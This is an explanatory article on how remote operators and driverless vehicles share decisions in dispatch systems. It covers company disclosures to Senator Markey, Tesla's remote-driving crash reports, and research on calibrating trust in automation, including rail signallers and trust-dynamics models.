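# Trust between remote operators and driverless vehicles in dispatch systems

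## What is a dispatch system for driverless vehicles, and what does trust mean in it?

A dispatch system for driverless vehicles consists of the software, communication links and people that a company uses to send vehicles on trips and help them when they get stuck. Driverless taxis, trucks and shuttles all depend on one. Each vehicle drives itself using an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that replace a human driver. Operators at an operations centre assign trips, watch for problems, answer the vehicles' requests for help and, at some companies, move vehicles remotely.

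Waymo, a US robotaxi company, reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had 3,000 vehicles, gave more than 400,000 rides a week and kept about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time. That is too few people to watch every vehicle, so the operators have to trust the vehicles to a large extent. The vehicles, in turn, act on answers from operators who may have looked at the scene for only a few seconds.

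### One trip through the system

In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. The replies from Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Waymo, together with the research literature, show in fair detail what happens on an ordinary trip.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) models a driverless vehicle's day as a chain of states, starting with the vehicle parked. A field worker unplugs the vehicle, checks that it is roadworthy and switches on its sensors. An operator connects to it, activates the automated driving system, clears it to leave, watches for a while and disconnects. The vehicle then drives without anyone watching it individually, though it keeps sending the control centre data such as its position. The paper treats this as the state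 the whole fleet should normally be in.

A passenger orders a ride, and software matches the order to a vehicle, which collects the passenger and sets off. A few streets later, its sensors detect an object in the lane that seems too large to drive over. (The object comes from a worked example in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels of driving automation.) The vehicle stops and sends a request to the operations centre. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium that wrote a best practice for remote assistance, calls the conditions that lead to such a request "triggers".

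The information an operator receives depends on the company. Motional's vehicles send a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another path, such as two consecutive lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Waymo matches each request with an operator certified for that type of question. In the SAE example, the operator looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed.

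Waymo says that requests are answered within seconds on average, and that the ADS resolves the vast majority of them itself before an answer arrives. The operator then returns to a pool and takes the next request, quite possibly from a different vehicle.

The trip can also end there. If the object is a fallen tree with no way round it, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, and the company may send someone out to it. In Wolf and colleagues' model, the operator then deactivates the ADS and a field worker removes the vehicle from the road.

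### Advice and control

The operator in the example never touched the brakes or the steering. The main distinction in SAE International's standard is between the dynamic driving task, which is the real-time work of steering, accelerating, braking and responding to the road, and strategic choices such as where to go and when to leave.

In *remote assistance*, a person at a distance gives the vehicle information or advice after an event has held it up, while the automated driving system (ADS) continues to perform the entire driving task. In *remote driving*, the person performs part or all of that task in real time and has the authority to override the ADS's control of the vehicle's motion.

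A remote operator who draws a whole new path around unannounced roadworks is assisting, because the automated driving system (ADS) still steers along the path and reacts to anyone who steps into it. Working the brake counts as driving, even for one second, so the distinction doesn't depend on how much the operator changes the route. SAE avoids the popular word "teleoperation" because authors use it inconsistently. Wolf and colleagues, for example, use it for both activities.

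Remote assistance and remote driving also expose people to different risks. A remote assistant depends on the vehicle to carry out the advice safely, and if the assistant is late to confirm that an object in the road is only a bag, the vehicle is just briefly delayed. A remote driver depends on the video link and on human reaction time, and a late braking command can be useless. Most of the companies that answered the senator rule out remote driving, while Tesla allows it as a last resort at up to 10 mph.

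### Who does what in the operations centre

J3016 names three remote roles for highly automated vehicles: the remote assistant, the remote driver and the dispatcher, who sends vehicles on trips. SAE defines the roles so that they do not overlap, but one person may move between them during a trip. For example, a dispatcher who steers a vehicle remotely is a remote driver while steering.

The monitor's role is harder to define, and J3016 has no separate category for it. Some researchers mean someone who oversees the fleet and notices when a message comes in. Others mean someone who watches one particular vehicle because something about it looks wrong. Waymo insists that its remote assistants do neither and only respond to requests from the vehicles. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests and connect to a vehicle when software assigns it to them. Where nobody watches the vehicles themselves,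 the company relies on each ADS to detect its own difficulties, so a vehicle that is making a mistake without detecting it sends no request.

Germany has put nearly all of these jobs under one legal title, the technical supervisor, and attaches legal duties to it. Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, worked from the draft law, the research literature and a workshop with developers, since there was no working centre of this kind for them to observe. They sorted the supervisor's tasks into seven groups:

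- monitoring the fleet for faults and requests
- releasing a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, or deactivating the ADS
- indirect control, in which the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre and the vehicle performs it
- direct control of the vehicle
- coordinating the fleet
- communicating with passengers, police and other people around the vehicle
- other duties, such as documenting incidents

The workshop then divided the tasks between two people. A dispatcher watches and coordinates the fleet, and passes a vehicle in difficulty to a "teleoperator". The teleoperator approves manoeuvres or takes control, then hands the case back to the dispatcher.

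Wolf and colleagues think it conceivable that one person could do all of this work for a fleet of a few vehicles. They also cite a counterargument from the psychologist Dix and colleagues, that understanding one vehicle's situation well enough to help takes so much attention that the same person cannot oversee a fleet at the same time. Splitting the work creates a different problem, because one person must then hand over to another. Schwindt and colleagues found almost no research on when this handover should happen or what information should go with it. They expected the problem to grow if teleoperators work for an outside firm that serves several fleets, an arrangement they thought likely. Such a teleoperator would have to judge vehicles from several companies, perhaps with quite different abilities, in the same shift.

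### The Duke operating concepts

*Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt at Duke University to fit driverless vehicles into existing dispatch work. It began with the people who already dispatch trucks, taxis, ambulances and road crews, and identified seven functions common to their jobs: communication, matching vehicles to needs, navigation support, dealing with contingencies, monitoring, paperwork and training. Dispatching driverless vehicles would also involve controlling them remotely, talking with passengers who have no driver to ask, and managing the fleet as a whole, for instance by turning every vehicle away from a collapsed bridge.

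Their opening example shows why they expected people to remain necessary. During the Thomas Fire in Southern California, navigation apps sent drivers towards closed roads near the flames because the software registered only that those roads had little traffic. A human driver may notice the smoke, but a driverless vehicle may need somebody elsewhere who knows about the fire.

The Duke team described five ways to organise the work:

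| Concept | Who runs the centre | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer dispatch | A carmaker, for vehicles it sells or leases | A new kind of centre, perhaps grown out of driver-help services such as General Motors' OnStar |
| Robotaxi dispatch | A ride-hailing company | A new centre for scheduling, passengers and stuck vehicles |
| Truck dispatch | A freight company | Existing dispatchers add remote control and supervise driverless trucks beside ordinary ones |
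| Public transport dispatch | A transit authority or its contractor | An existing control room adds driverless shuttles, their passengers and remote control |
| State or regional dispatch | A public road authority | Existing staff coordinate with the fleets' own dispatchers, and control vehicles only as a backup |

The team expected real centres to combine these concepts. Its workload simulation suggested that even light duties of the new kind could overload a single regional dispatcher.

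For remote control, Cummings and colleagues preferred "goal-based supervisory control", in which the operator gives a command such as "pull forward five feet and move ten feet to the right" and the vehicle carries it out. Delays on the link matter much less than with a remote steering wheel, and operators need less training, but freeing a badly stuck vehicle may take a long series of small commands. They thought remote driving was probably safe only under 10 mph, the limit Tesla now applies.

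The comparison with older dispatch work now suits some fleets better than others. By 2020 Waymo had already split the job into dispatch, "fleet response" and rider support. It now rejects the analogy with aircraft dispatchers, arguing that they follow a flight from beginning to end while its own staff see a vehicle only while answering a question. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says its staff advise a truck the way traditional dispatchers advise human drivers. The Duke model therefore seems to fit freight better than taxis. A later paper, *Human Supervision of Autonomous Vehicle Fleet Operations and Associated Passenger Communications* (2026), draws its comparison from automated trains and airport-style people movers, and describes a single centre that would oversee several fleets across a district.

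### Trust, reliance and calibration

In all of these arrangements, the operator depends on a machine they can only partly observe. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or another person, will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. An operator's goal is a safe and completed trip. The situation is uncertain because the operator sees the street through cameras, and the operator is vulnerable because a wrong go-ahead may injure someone.

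Trust in this sense is an attitude, while *reliance* is behaviour, such as approving the vehicle's plan or leaving the vehicle alone. Lee and See distinguish the two because other factors also affect reliance, including workload, time pressure and the operator's confidence in their own skill. An operator with six requests waiting may approve a plan they have doubts about. Another may trust the vehicle but still check it because the rules require a check. A log of approvals therefore records reliance and is a poor measure of trust on its own.

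The management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, connects the two definitions by saying that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. On this account, an operator could trust a vehicle equally on an empty street and outside a school, but still be more willing to approve its plan on the empty street.

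*Calibration* is the match between trust and what the system can do. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust below it. Their example of overtrust is the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

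Lee and See add that trust should distinguish between the functions of a system and follow changes in its ability over time. An operator might have an accurate overall opinion of a vehicle and still trust it too much at roadworks and too little on clear roads. An opinion of Motional's vehicles formed in 2022 would also be out of date, because the company reports that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions that year and account for about 6% now.

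The costs are easiest to see at the moment when a vehicle proposes a plan and the operator has to respond.

| | Operator accepts | Operator intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle's plan is right** | The trip continues after a few seconds | Needless delay, perhaps a blocked lane, and perhaps a worse plan than the vehicle's own |
| **Vehicle's plan is wrong** | The error goes ahead with human approval and may cause a crash | The operator catches the error, at the price of some time and attention |

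Accepting a wrong plan is usually a more serious error than overriding a right one, but operators should still accept a plan when the chance of error is small enough. Let *p* be the chance that the plan is wrong, *A* the harm from accepting a wrong plan and *B* the harm from overriding a right one. If intervening always repairs a wrong plan, the average harm is *pA* from accepting and (1 − *p*)*B* from intervening, so accepting is better as long as *p* is below *B*/(*A* + *B*). For example, if a wrong acceptance is 99 times as harmful as a needless intervention, the operator should accept whenever the chance of error is under 1 in 100. Operators don't do this calculation for each request, and rely on their trust in the vehicle instead of an estimate of *p*. Calibration matters because too much or too little trust leads them to repeatedly accept plans they should override or override plans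 they should accept.

A single bad outcome is weak evidence that an operator trusts a vehicle too much or too little. If a vehicle's plans are right 999 times in 1,000, an operator with well-calibrated trust will still sometimes approve a wrong one. Overtrust and undertrust show up as patterns over many decisions.

### Reliance in both directions

The calculation above assumed that the operator's correction is always right, but operators make mistakes, and the vehicle acts on what they tell it. In the SAE example, the ADS had classed the object as too large to drive over, and it moved because a person said the object was a bag. If the person had mistaken a lump of concrete for a bag, the vehicle would have acted on that mistake, since its own sensors had failed to identify the object.

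A vehicle can also rely on its operator too much or too little, although "trust" is the wrong word for this because a vehicle has no attitudes. An ADS that follows every instruction will carry out the operator's errors, while one that rejects too many will sit in the road even when the operator has given a correct answer. The companies say that their vehicles refuse unsafe advice, but Senator Markey's office argues that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this.

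The two kinds of reliance can also reinforce each other. An operator may approve a doubtful plan quickly, believing the vehicle will stop if anything is in the way. The vehicle may then go ahead where it would otherwise have waited, because a person has approved the plan. The same mistake can then pass both checks, even though they seem independent.

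## Who has the final say when operator and vehicle disagree?

Operator and vehicle can disagree in two ways. The operator may want the vehicle to move when the automated driving system (ADS) won't, or may want to stop it when it is about to do something the operator thinks is wrong. The companies' letters to Senator Markey deal mostly with the first case and contain very little about the second. In the first case, six of the seven companies give the vehicle the final say. An operator can suggest a path, but the vehicle takes it only if the ADS finds it safe. Tesla is the exception, because its operators can take over and drive.

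### Advice the vehicle can refuse

At Waymo and Aurora, the operator can only advise. Aurora says its trucks act on a suggestion only when the automated driving system can find a safe way to do so, and that it built them without remote steering, braking or acceleration. If no operator answers a truck's request, the truck is supposed to stay safe, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

In an example from Waymo, a remote assistant suggested a route, but the vehicle waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. When the road cleared, the vehicle backed up to make space, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the vehicle did so. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, likewise says its robotaxi will not follow guidance that conflicts with what is in front of it, even if the operator is looking at outdated video.

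In this design, the operator trusts the vehicle to carry out advice safely and to detect anything that has changed since the operator looked, while the vehicle relies on the operator to interpret ambiguous scenes. The vehicle's power to refuse advice therefore protects against some errors much better than others. Its sensors will probably detect a pedestrian who steps into a suggested path, but they may not detect a problem if the operator says a road is open when the police have closed it, because the path is physically clear. An error of interpretation got through in Austin, where a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

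Suppose, for illustration, that an operator suggests an unsafe path once in 100 requests, and the automated driving system (ADS) fails to recognise one in 100 unsafe paths. If these failures are unrelated, both occur once in 10,000 requests. But vehicles tend to request help in scenes that their software interprets poorly, so the ADS probably fails more often during requests than average. If it misses half of the unsafe paths in those scenes, both fail once in 200 requests.

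A Waymo operator has a weaker veto than the vehicle does. Waymo's automated driving system may send the operator a question even when it could confidently proceed, and it usually resolves the question before anyone replies. The vehicle may therefore have moved before an operator who disagrees can object.

### Approval at May Mobility

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, seems to give its operators more power to say no. When a vehicle might need to go beyond its pre-approved driving behaviour, it proposes an option, and the operator approves it or suggests another. The ADS must then validate the operator's choice, and May Mobility says the system can reject, adjust or delay it if conditions on the road require.

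An unusual manoeuvre appears to need agreement from both sides. The operator can catch a bad proposal before the vehicle acts on it, and the vehicle can detect when an approved option has become unsafe. The operator has to trust the vehicle to make that second check properly, while the vehicle relies on the operator to judge whether leaving its normal limits is sensible. The arrangement depends on operators examining each proposal carefully, and an operator who has approved a long run of sound ones may examine the next less closely.

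Motional works in a similar way, but in unusual conditions, such as an emergency scene, its operators may also direct the vehicle to move or to stop while they work out what is going on. This is one of the few places in the letters where a company describes an operator halting a vehicle, and even then the ADS carries out the manoeuvre.

The drawback of giving the vehicle a veto is that it can be wrong to refuse. If the operator correctly sees that a lane is clear but the ADS disagrees, nobody at an advice-only company can force the vehicle forward. It waits until the ADS changes its assessment or somebody arrives in person. The wait is a nuisance on a quiet street, but a vehicle stopped in a fast lane is a hazard.

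### Waymo's tool for clearing a fast lane

Waymo has built a tool for moving a vehicle that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained operator in the United States can prompt the vehicle to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. In February 2026, Waymo told Senator Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

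Whether this is remote driving is debatable. WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* describes it as remote driving at up to 2 mph, while Waymo says it has never used remote driving and presents the tool as an additional safeguard. If the ADS still monitors for obstacles during the manoeuvre and can stop even if the operator has told it to proceed, the operator is giving a very restricted kind of advice, but if it simply carries out the command, a person is driving, though slowly and with almost no choice about direction. It is unclear from Waymo's letter which is the case.

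### Direct control at Tesla

Tesla's operators also begin with advice. They can change the vehicle's path or destination, reboot its systems, or move it a short way forwards or backwards. Tesla says they may take direct control only after trying everything else.

The company requires the vehicle to be moving at 2 mph or less, though another passage of the letter says it must be stationary. The ADS must also grant access. The system checks connection quality and vehicle health before accepting commands, then limits acceleration and caps speed at 10 mph.

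The vehicle can therefore overrule the operator mainly at the start, by denying access to the controls. Tesla did not tell the senator whether the ADS will still brake for an obstacle once a person is driving, or whether it can take control back. This is the most important gap in its account, because these abilities determine whether there is a second check on the operator. Without one, an operator who takes over can move a vehicle that stopped by mistake, but can also move one that was right to refuse.

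| Design | The operator must trust the vehicle to | The vehicle relies on the operator for | Errors the operator can catch | Errors the vehicle can catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice (Waymo, Aurora) | Carry out advice safely and notice changes | The meaning of an ambiguous scene | A needless stop, or a misreading the vehicle has asked about | A suggested path that is blocked or soon will be |
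| Approval (May Mobility) | Check an approved option again before acting | A judgement on leaving its normal limits | A bad proposal, before the vehicle moves | An approved option that has become unsafe |
| 2 mph tool (Waymo) | Hold the set speed and steering angle | A judgement that the way to the shoulder is clear | A vehicle staying put in a fast lane | Undisclosed |
| Direct control (Tesla) | Show the scene accurately and obey promptly | Nearly every driving decision | A wrong refusal to move | A takeover at too high a speed or over a poor link; the rest is undisclosed |

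### Is the operator a dispatcher?

The letters also differ on what to call these people. Waymo rejects Senator Markey's comparison of them to aircraft dispatchers, while Aurora likens its own specialists to traditional truck dispatchers.

The two companies describe much the same job, in which a vehicle requests help, a person responds, and the vehicle's software determines how to use the response. They differ over what makes someone a dispatcher. Aurora's comparison rests on authority, since a truck dispatcher can tell a driver about a closed road but the driver still controls the truck. Waymo objects because an aircraft dispatcher must pay attention to a flight whether or not the pilot calls. Waymo may also have a practical motive, because aircraft dispatchers in the United States need a federal licence and the comparison invites similar rules for remote assistants.

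Aurora's analogy is also inexact, because either a human truck driver or a dispatcher can start a conversation. The driver can call with a vague worry, and the dispatcher can call after hearing about a wildfire. Aurora describes its specialists as responding to triggers that the truck sends in certain scenarios. If that is all they do, the truck has to detect a problem before a specialist gets involved.

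Suppose the automated driving system (ADS) detects 95 out of every 100 situations that it is handling badly. The other five never reach an operator, so hiring more operators or training them better will not help with those. Only a better ADS, or someone who monitors the vehicle without waiting for an alert, can help.

People in the car do some of this watching, but an empty robotaxi has no one to do it. Tesla's operators respond to calls from riders as well as from vehicles, and a rider may well notice that a car is heading the wrong way before the car's software detects the error. Until January 2026, Tesla also had an employee, called a safety monitor, in each robotaxi, and some of its cars still carried one months later. In two of the company's crashes, the monitor had asked the remote team for help.

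Watchers in the operations centre would fill part of the gap, but people are bad at watching something that almost never goes wrong. Suppose each vehicle makes one mistake that it fails to notice in every 10,000 hours of driving. Someone watching ten vehicles would see such a mistake about once in 1,000 hours, or roughly every six months of full-time work. Boredom would be hard to avoid, and so would complacency, since six uneventful months are good evidence that the vehicles can manage. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* were similarly responsible for a navigation system that normally worked, and they did not notice it had failed until the ship ran aground. The comparison is imperfect because an operations centre can rotate its staff more easily than a ship can, but the basic difficulty is the same.

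A company without watchers depends on its vehicles to detect when they are in trouble, while a company with watchers depends on them to stay alert and may come to count on them for more than they can deliver. Zoox is somewhere in between. It says its operators monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a vehicle requests help. That probably means they track where the vehicles are and whether they are working, without judging how each one drives.

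### The case for and against remote driving

Tesla argues that direct control gets a stuck vehicle out of the way sooner. Without it, the vehicle has to wait for a police officer, a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it and move it manually. Waymo rejects remote driving, but its unused tool suggests that it sees some merit in this argument, at least where traffic is fast.

The argument for remote driving is stronger when the car has no controls inside. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator. An officer who reaches a stranded Cybercab cannot get in and drive it away. Remote driving is still avoidable, though. Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi also has no steering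 wheel, and Zoox limits its operators to guidance.

The first argument against giving the operator the final say is delay. The picture takes time to reach the operator, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to travel back. If these delays total one second, a vehicle travels more than 13 metres before it responds at 30 mph, about 4.5 metres at 10 mph, and about 0.9 metres at 2 mph. A low speed limit is therefore a fairly good remedy for delay, and it also makes any collision much less severe.

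A speed limit does less to address the operator's limited view. Futurism lists incomplete awareness of the scene alongside latency as an inherent risk of direct control, and Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) adds that a remote driver has no physical feel for the vehicle. A person in the driver's seat can lean forward to check a gap, feel a wheel starting to climb a kerb, or get out and look. Driving slowly gives a remote driver, who has only the cameras, more time to study the picture, but it doesn't reveal anything the cameras miss.

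Aurora also objects to remote driving on security grounds. Its trucks have no function for remote steering or braking, so an intruder who broke into the system could not drive one. A company that builds remote controls for its own staff has to prevent anyone else from using them. Tesla requires a hardware login for each connection and encrypts the link, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

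Whether the operator or the vehicle should have the final say depends on how often vehicles get stuck somewhere dangerous, how long a person takes to reach them, and how often remote drivers hit things. Of these, only remote drivers' collisions have much of a public record.

### What the crash reports show

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the regulator. Tesla used to withhold its crash descriptions as confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether a person had been driving remotely. In May 2026 the descriptions of 17 crashes became public, and two of those crashes involved a remote driver. Later reports include three more such crashes.

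| Date | Place | What the remotely driven car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after turning left and mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | An SUV parked opposite a concrete mixer truck | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster in an alley, opposite a utility pole | 1 mph |

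The details of the August crashes come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which summarizes Electrek's reporting. All five crashes had small consequences. The safety monitor in the July 2025 crash had minor injuries and did not go to hospital, and none of the cars was carrying a passenger.

Every object on the list was stationary, and every speed was within Tesla's limit of 10 mph. Latency is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At 0.4 mph a car moves only about 18 centimetres in a second. A one-second delay could matter in a very tight gap, but it seems at least as likely that the operator misjudged the gap's width. In the Houston report, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), Tesla calls the stump "hidden". Noah Goodall, an independent researcher, told WIRED that the two earlier crashes raise questions about latency and about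 how much the remote operator can see, and at what resolution.

Tesla reported its ADS as engaged in all five crashes. Either the software was not guarding against collisions once a person had taken over, or it was and failed to prevent these. Any sensor might have missed the stump, but a robotaxi should detect a fence, a barricade, a parked SUV and a dumpster. The first explanation therefore looks more likely, though Tesla has not confirmed it.

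These cases don't prove that the vehicle was right each time and the human wrong. In July 2025 the car would not go forward, so the operator accelerated, turned left and hit a fence. The crash shows that the operator chose a bad path, but not that the path the car would not take was unsafe. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical newsletter about Tesla, found that in four of the five cases the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Remote drivers therefore tend to start in places the software has already failed to handle, some of which would be difficult for a driver in the car too.

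By Motorhead's count, the five crashes are about an eighth of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla had reported since July 2025. That fraction is little help in judging how risky a takeover is, because Tesla does not disclose how many takeovers there are. An intervention that goes well produces no crash report, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision is true by definition. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would be a terrible record, but many people would accept five minor collisions in 50,000 takeovers in return for clearer roads.

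The count of five takes some care to establish, because the reports' field for the type of driver or operator does not always show that a remote operator was involved. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), Tesla entered "None" in that field for the January 2026 crash, although the description says that a teleoperator had taken control. Motorhead found that two of the five reports do not mark a remote operator in the field, so a search of that field alone would miss them.

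Motorhead also looked through more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none that describes a remote operator driving. This supports the two companies' statements that their operators do not drive. It is much weaker evidence that advice is safer than direct control. If an operator wrongly tells a vehicle that the way is clear and it hits something, the ADS was still driving, so a search for remote driving would miss the crash.

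Senator Markey asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the information as confidential, Aurora repeated that its specialists only advise, and Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey said that none of the seven companies had disclosed how often operators step in.

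## How does an operator's trust in the vehicles form and change?

An operator has a few seconds to decide whether to accept a vehicle's plan, and they form most of their opinion of the vehicle before the request arrives. That opinion comes from earlier requests, training, and views about machines that they held before they took the job.

### What trust is built on

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trusting an automated system. *Performance* is what the system does, such as how often a vehicle's proposed paths turn out to be safe. *Process* is how it works. An operator who knows that a vehicle relies heavily on a stored map will doubt it on a street where a crew started digging this morning. *Purpose* is what the designers built it for. When it snows, an operator can reasonably distrust a vehicle designed for dry city streets, even without having seen it fail in snow. According to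 the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, early models of trust in automation concentrated on performance, and later work added the intentions that people attribute to a system.

An operator can rely on a vehicle's record of good performance only in situations like the ones in the record. Learning how the vehicle works is harder, but it lets the operator predict what the vehicle will do in new situations.

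*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, a paper about power-grid operators, describes Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust, which differ in where the trust comes from. *Dispositional* trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. *Situational* trust depends on the current circumstances. *Learned* trust is the person's evaluation of a particular system, based on past experience and the current interaction.

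The dispositional layer can strongly affect how trust changes. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, showed people online a simulated automated car driving through ten intersections and asked them to rate their trust after each. At some intersections the car braked late and hard. The researchers could sort the participants into a "confident" group and a "skeptical" one. The confident group started with more trust, lost it more slowly when the car drove badly, and had more trust during the recovery. Two operators could therefore work identical shifts and end up trusting the same vehicles to different degrees.

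People also weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. In the 1990s Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose pumps and heater could work automatically or by hand. Participants tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than their own skill, and to take manual control when they trusted it less. An operator who is very confident in their ability to read street scenes may therefore overrule a vehicle that deserves more trust.

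Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, doubt that trust and self-confidence are separate, as Lee and Moray treated them. They gave 75 people a picture-recognition test with an imperfect automated adviser. Participants answered alone, saw the advice, then gave a final answer. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points out of 100 when the person's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 points when it was right, so people seem to give a machine more credit for help they needed.

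### The rail signallers

Most of this research uses students and simulators. For *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched experienced staff work with a real system in four British railway signalling centres. Software called Automated Route Setting (ARS) sets the routes for trains, following the timetable and choosing which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next. Signallers monitor ARS and can intervene by setting a route before ARS does or by disabling it on one stretch of track. They rarely turn it off completely.

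The researchers observed each of eight workstations three times, always from 4:30 to 6:00 p.m., so that signallers at the same workstation faced nearly the same trains. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all men with at least five years' experience of ARS. Every five seconds, an observer coded what the signaller was doing.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and nothing else | 48% | 16–73% |
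| Quiet time, such as chatting, reading or making tea | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS on a five-point scale. To link the ratings to behaviour, the researchers classed each person as low, medium or high on monitoring, intervention and quiet time, relative to the others at the same workstation. They left out repeat observations and two disrupted sessions, which reduced the sample to 19 people. They then compared the low and high groups with t-tests. The intervention comparison was between groups of eight and five people.

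Seven statements separated the two intervention groups at the 5% level:

| Statement, in brief | Group that agreed more | t |
|---|---|---|
| I understand how ARS works | Low intervention | 2.85 |
| I understand why it makes its decisions | Low intervention | 2.78 |
| I trust ARS | Low intervention | 2.48 |
| I can rely on it to function as it should | Low intervention | 2.43 |
| It gives explicit information on its intended actions | Low intervention | 2.39 |
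| I feel certain it will cope, even without a reason to expect so | Low intervention | 2.37 |
| It is very unpredictable | High intervention | −2.34 |

The groups did not differ in their answers to any statement about competence, and the amount of monitoring was unrelated to any answer. Signallers with more quiet time found ARS easier to understand and had more faith in its decisions when they were unsure about them. Balfe and colleagues think this could lead to complacency.

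They conclude that understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems. The data support a narrower claim, because every signaller was judging the same ARS software and all of them agreed that it performs well in normal conditions. If reliability hardly varied between signallers, it could not explain why they behaved differently. A much less reliable ARS might well have changed how all of them worked.

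The statistics are also fragile. Nineteen statements and three activities make 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach the 5% level by chance. Nine did, which is encouraging, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for so many tests. With only 13 people, the difference between a t of 2.85 for understanding and 2.43 for reliability means very little. The study also doesn't show whether understanding ARS leads signallers to leave it alone. Leaving it alone may instead lead them to feel that they understand it, since the questionnaire recorded only how well they thought they understood ARS. One man, observed twice at the same workstation on days without problems, intervened far more on one day than on the other, so intervention doesn't depend only on who the signaller is.

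Still, the finding fits fleets in one respect, because a company's operators all work with much the same vehicles. If some operators overrule the vehicles far more often than their colleagues do, differences in understanding are a more plausible explanation than the vehicles' reliability.

The signallers' answers also complicate Lee and Moray's comparison between trust and self-confidence. Most considered ARS less competent than themselves, and their overall trust in it was neutral, yet they kept it running in all but one observation. They strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers learn which situations to trust it in and take over in the others. Such selective trust is better calibrated than uniformly high or low trust would be.

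A robotaxi operator has fewer chances to learn such a set. The signaller sees ARS handle hundreds of ordinary trains, while a Waymo operator sees a vehicle only when it sends a question. The operator therefore misses the long stretches in which the vehicle drives well, which could make it look worse than it is, and the mistakes it doesn't detect, which could make it look better. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

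### A model of how trust moves

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a formal account of how experience changes trust. A person's trust at any moment is a number between 0 and 1:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* stands for accumulated good experience and *b* for accumulated bad experience. Each success adds an amount *s* to *a*, and each failure adds an amount *f* to *b*. The starting values represent the opinion that the person brings along. (In the full model, trust follows a beta distribution, a bell-like or lopsided curve confined between 0 and 1, and the fraction above is its average.)

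Suppose, for illustration, that a new operator starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and that a success counts for 1 and a failure for 10.

| Stage | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| After 20 successes | 22 | 1 | 0.96 |
| After one failure | 22 | 11 | 0.67 |
| After 220 more successes | 242 | 11 | 0.96 |

In this model, one failure cancels the effect of 20 successes, and the operator then needs 220 successes to return to their earlier level of trust. If the same operator had seen 1,000 successes first, the failure would have reduced trust only from 0.999 to 0.989. Each success or failure therefore changes a new operator's trust much more than a veteran's.

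Guo and Yang built the model around three regularities from earlier experiments: current trust depends on trust a moment earlier, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with repeated use. They tested it on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones whose threat detector was imperfect. The model learned from each person's first ten ratings and then received a new rating every ten trials. Its typical error was 0.072 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, the fitted *f* was larger than *s*.

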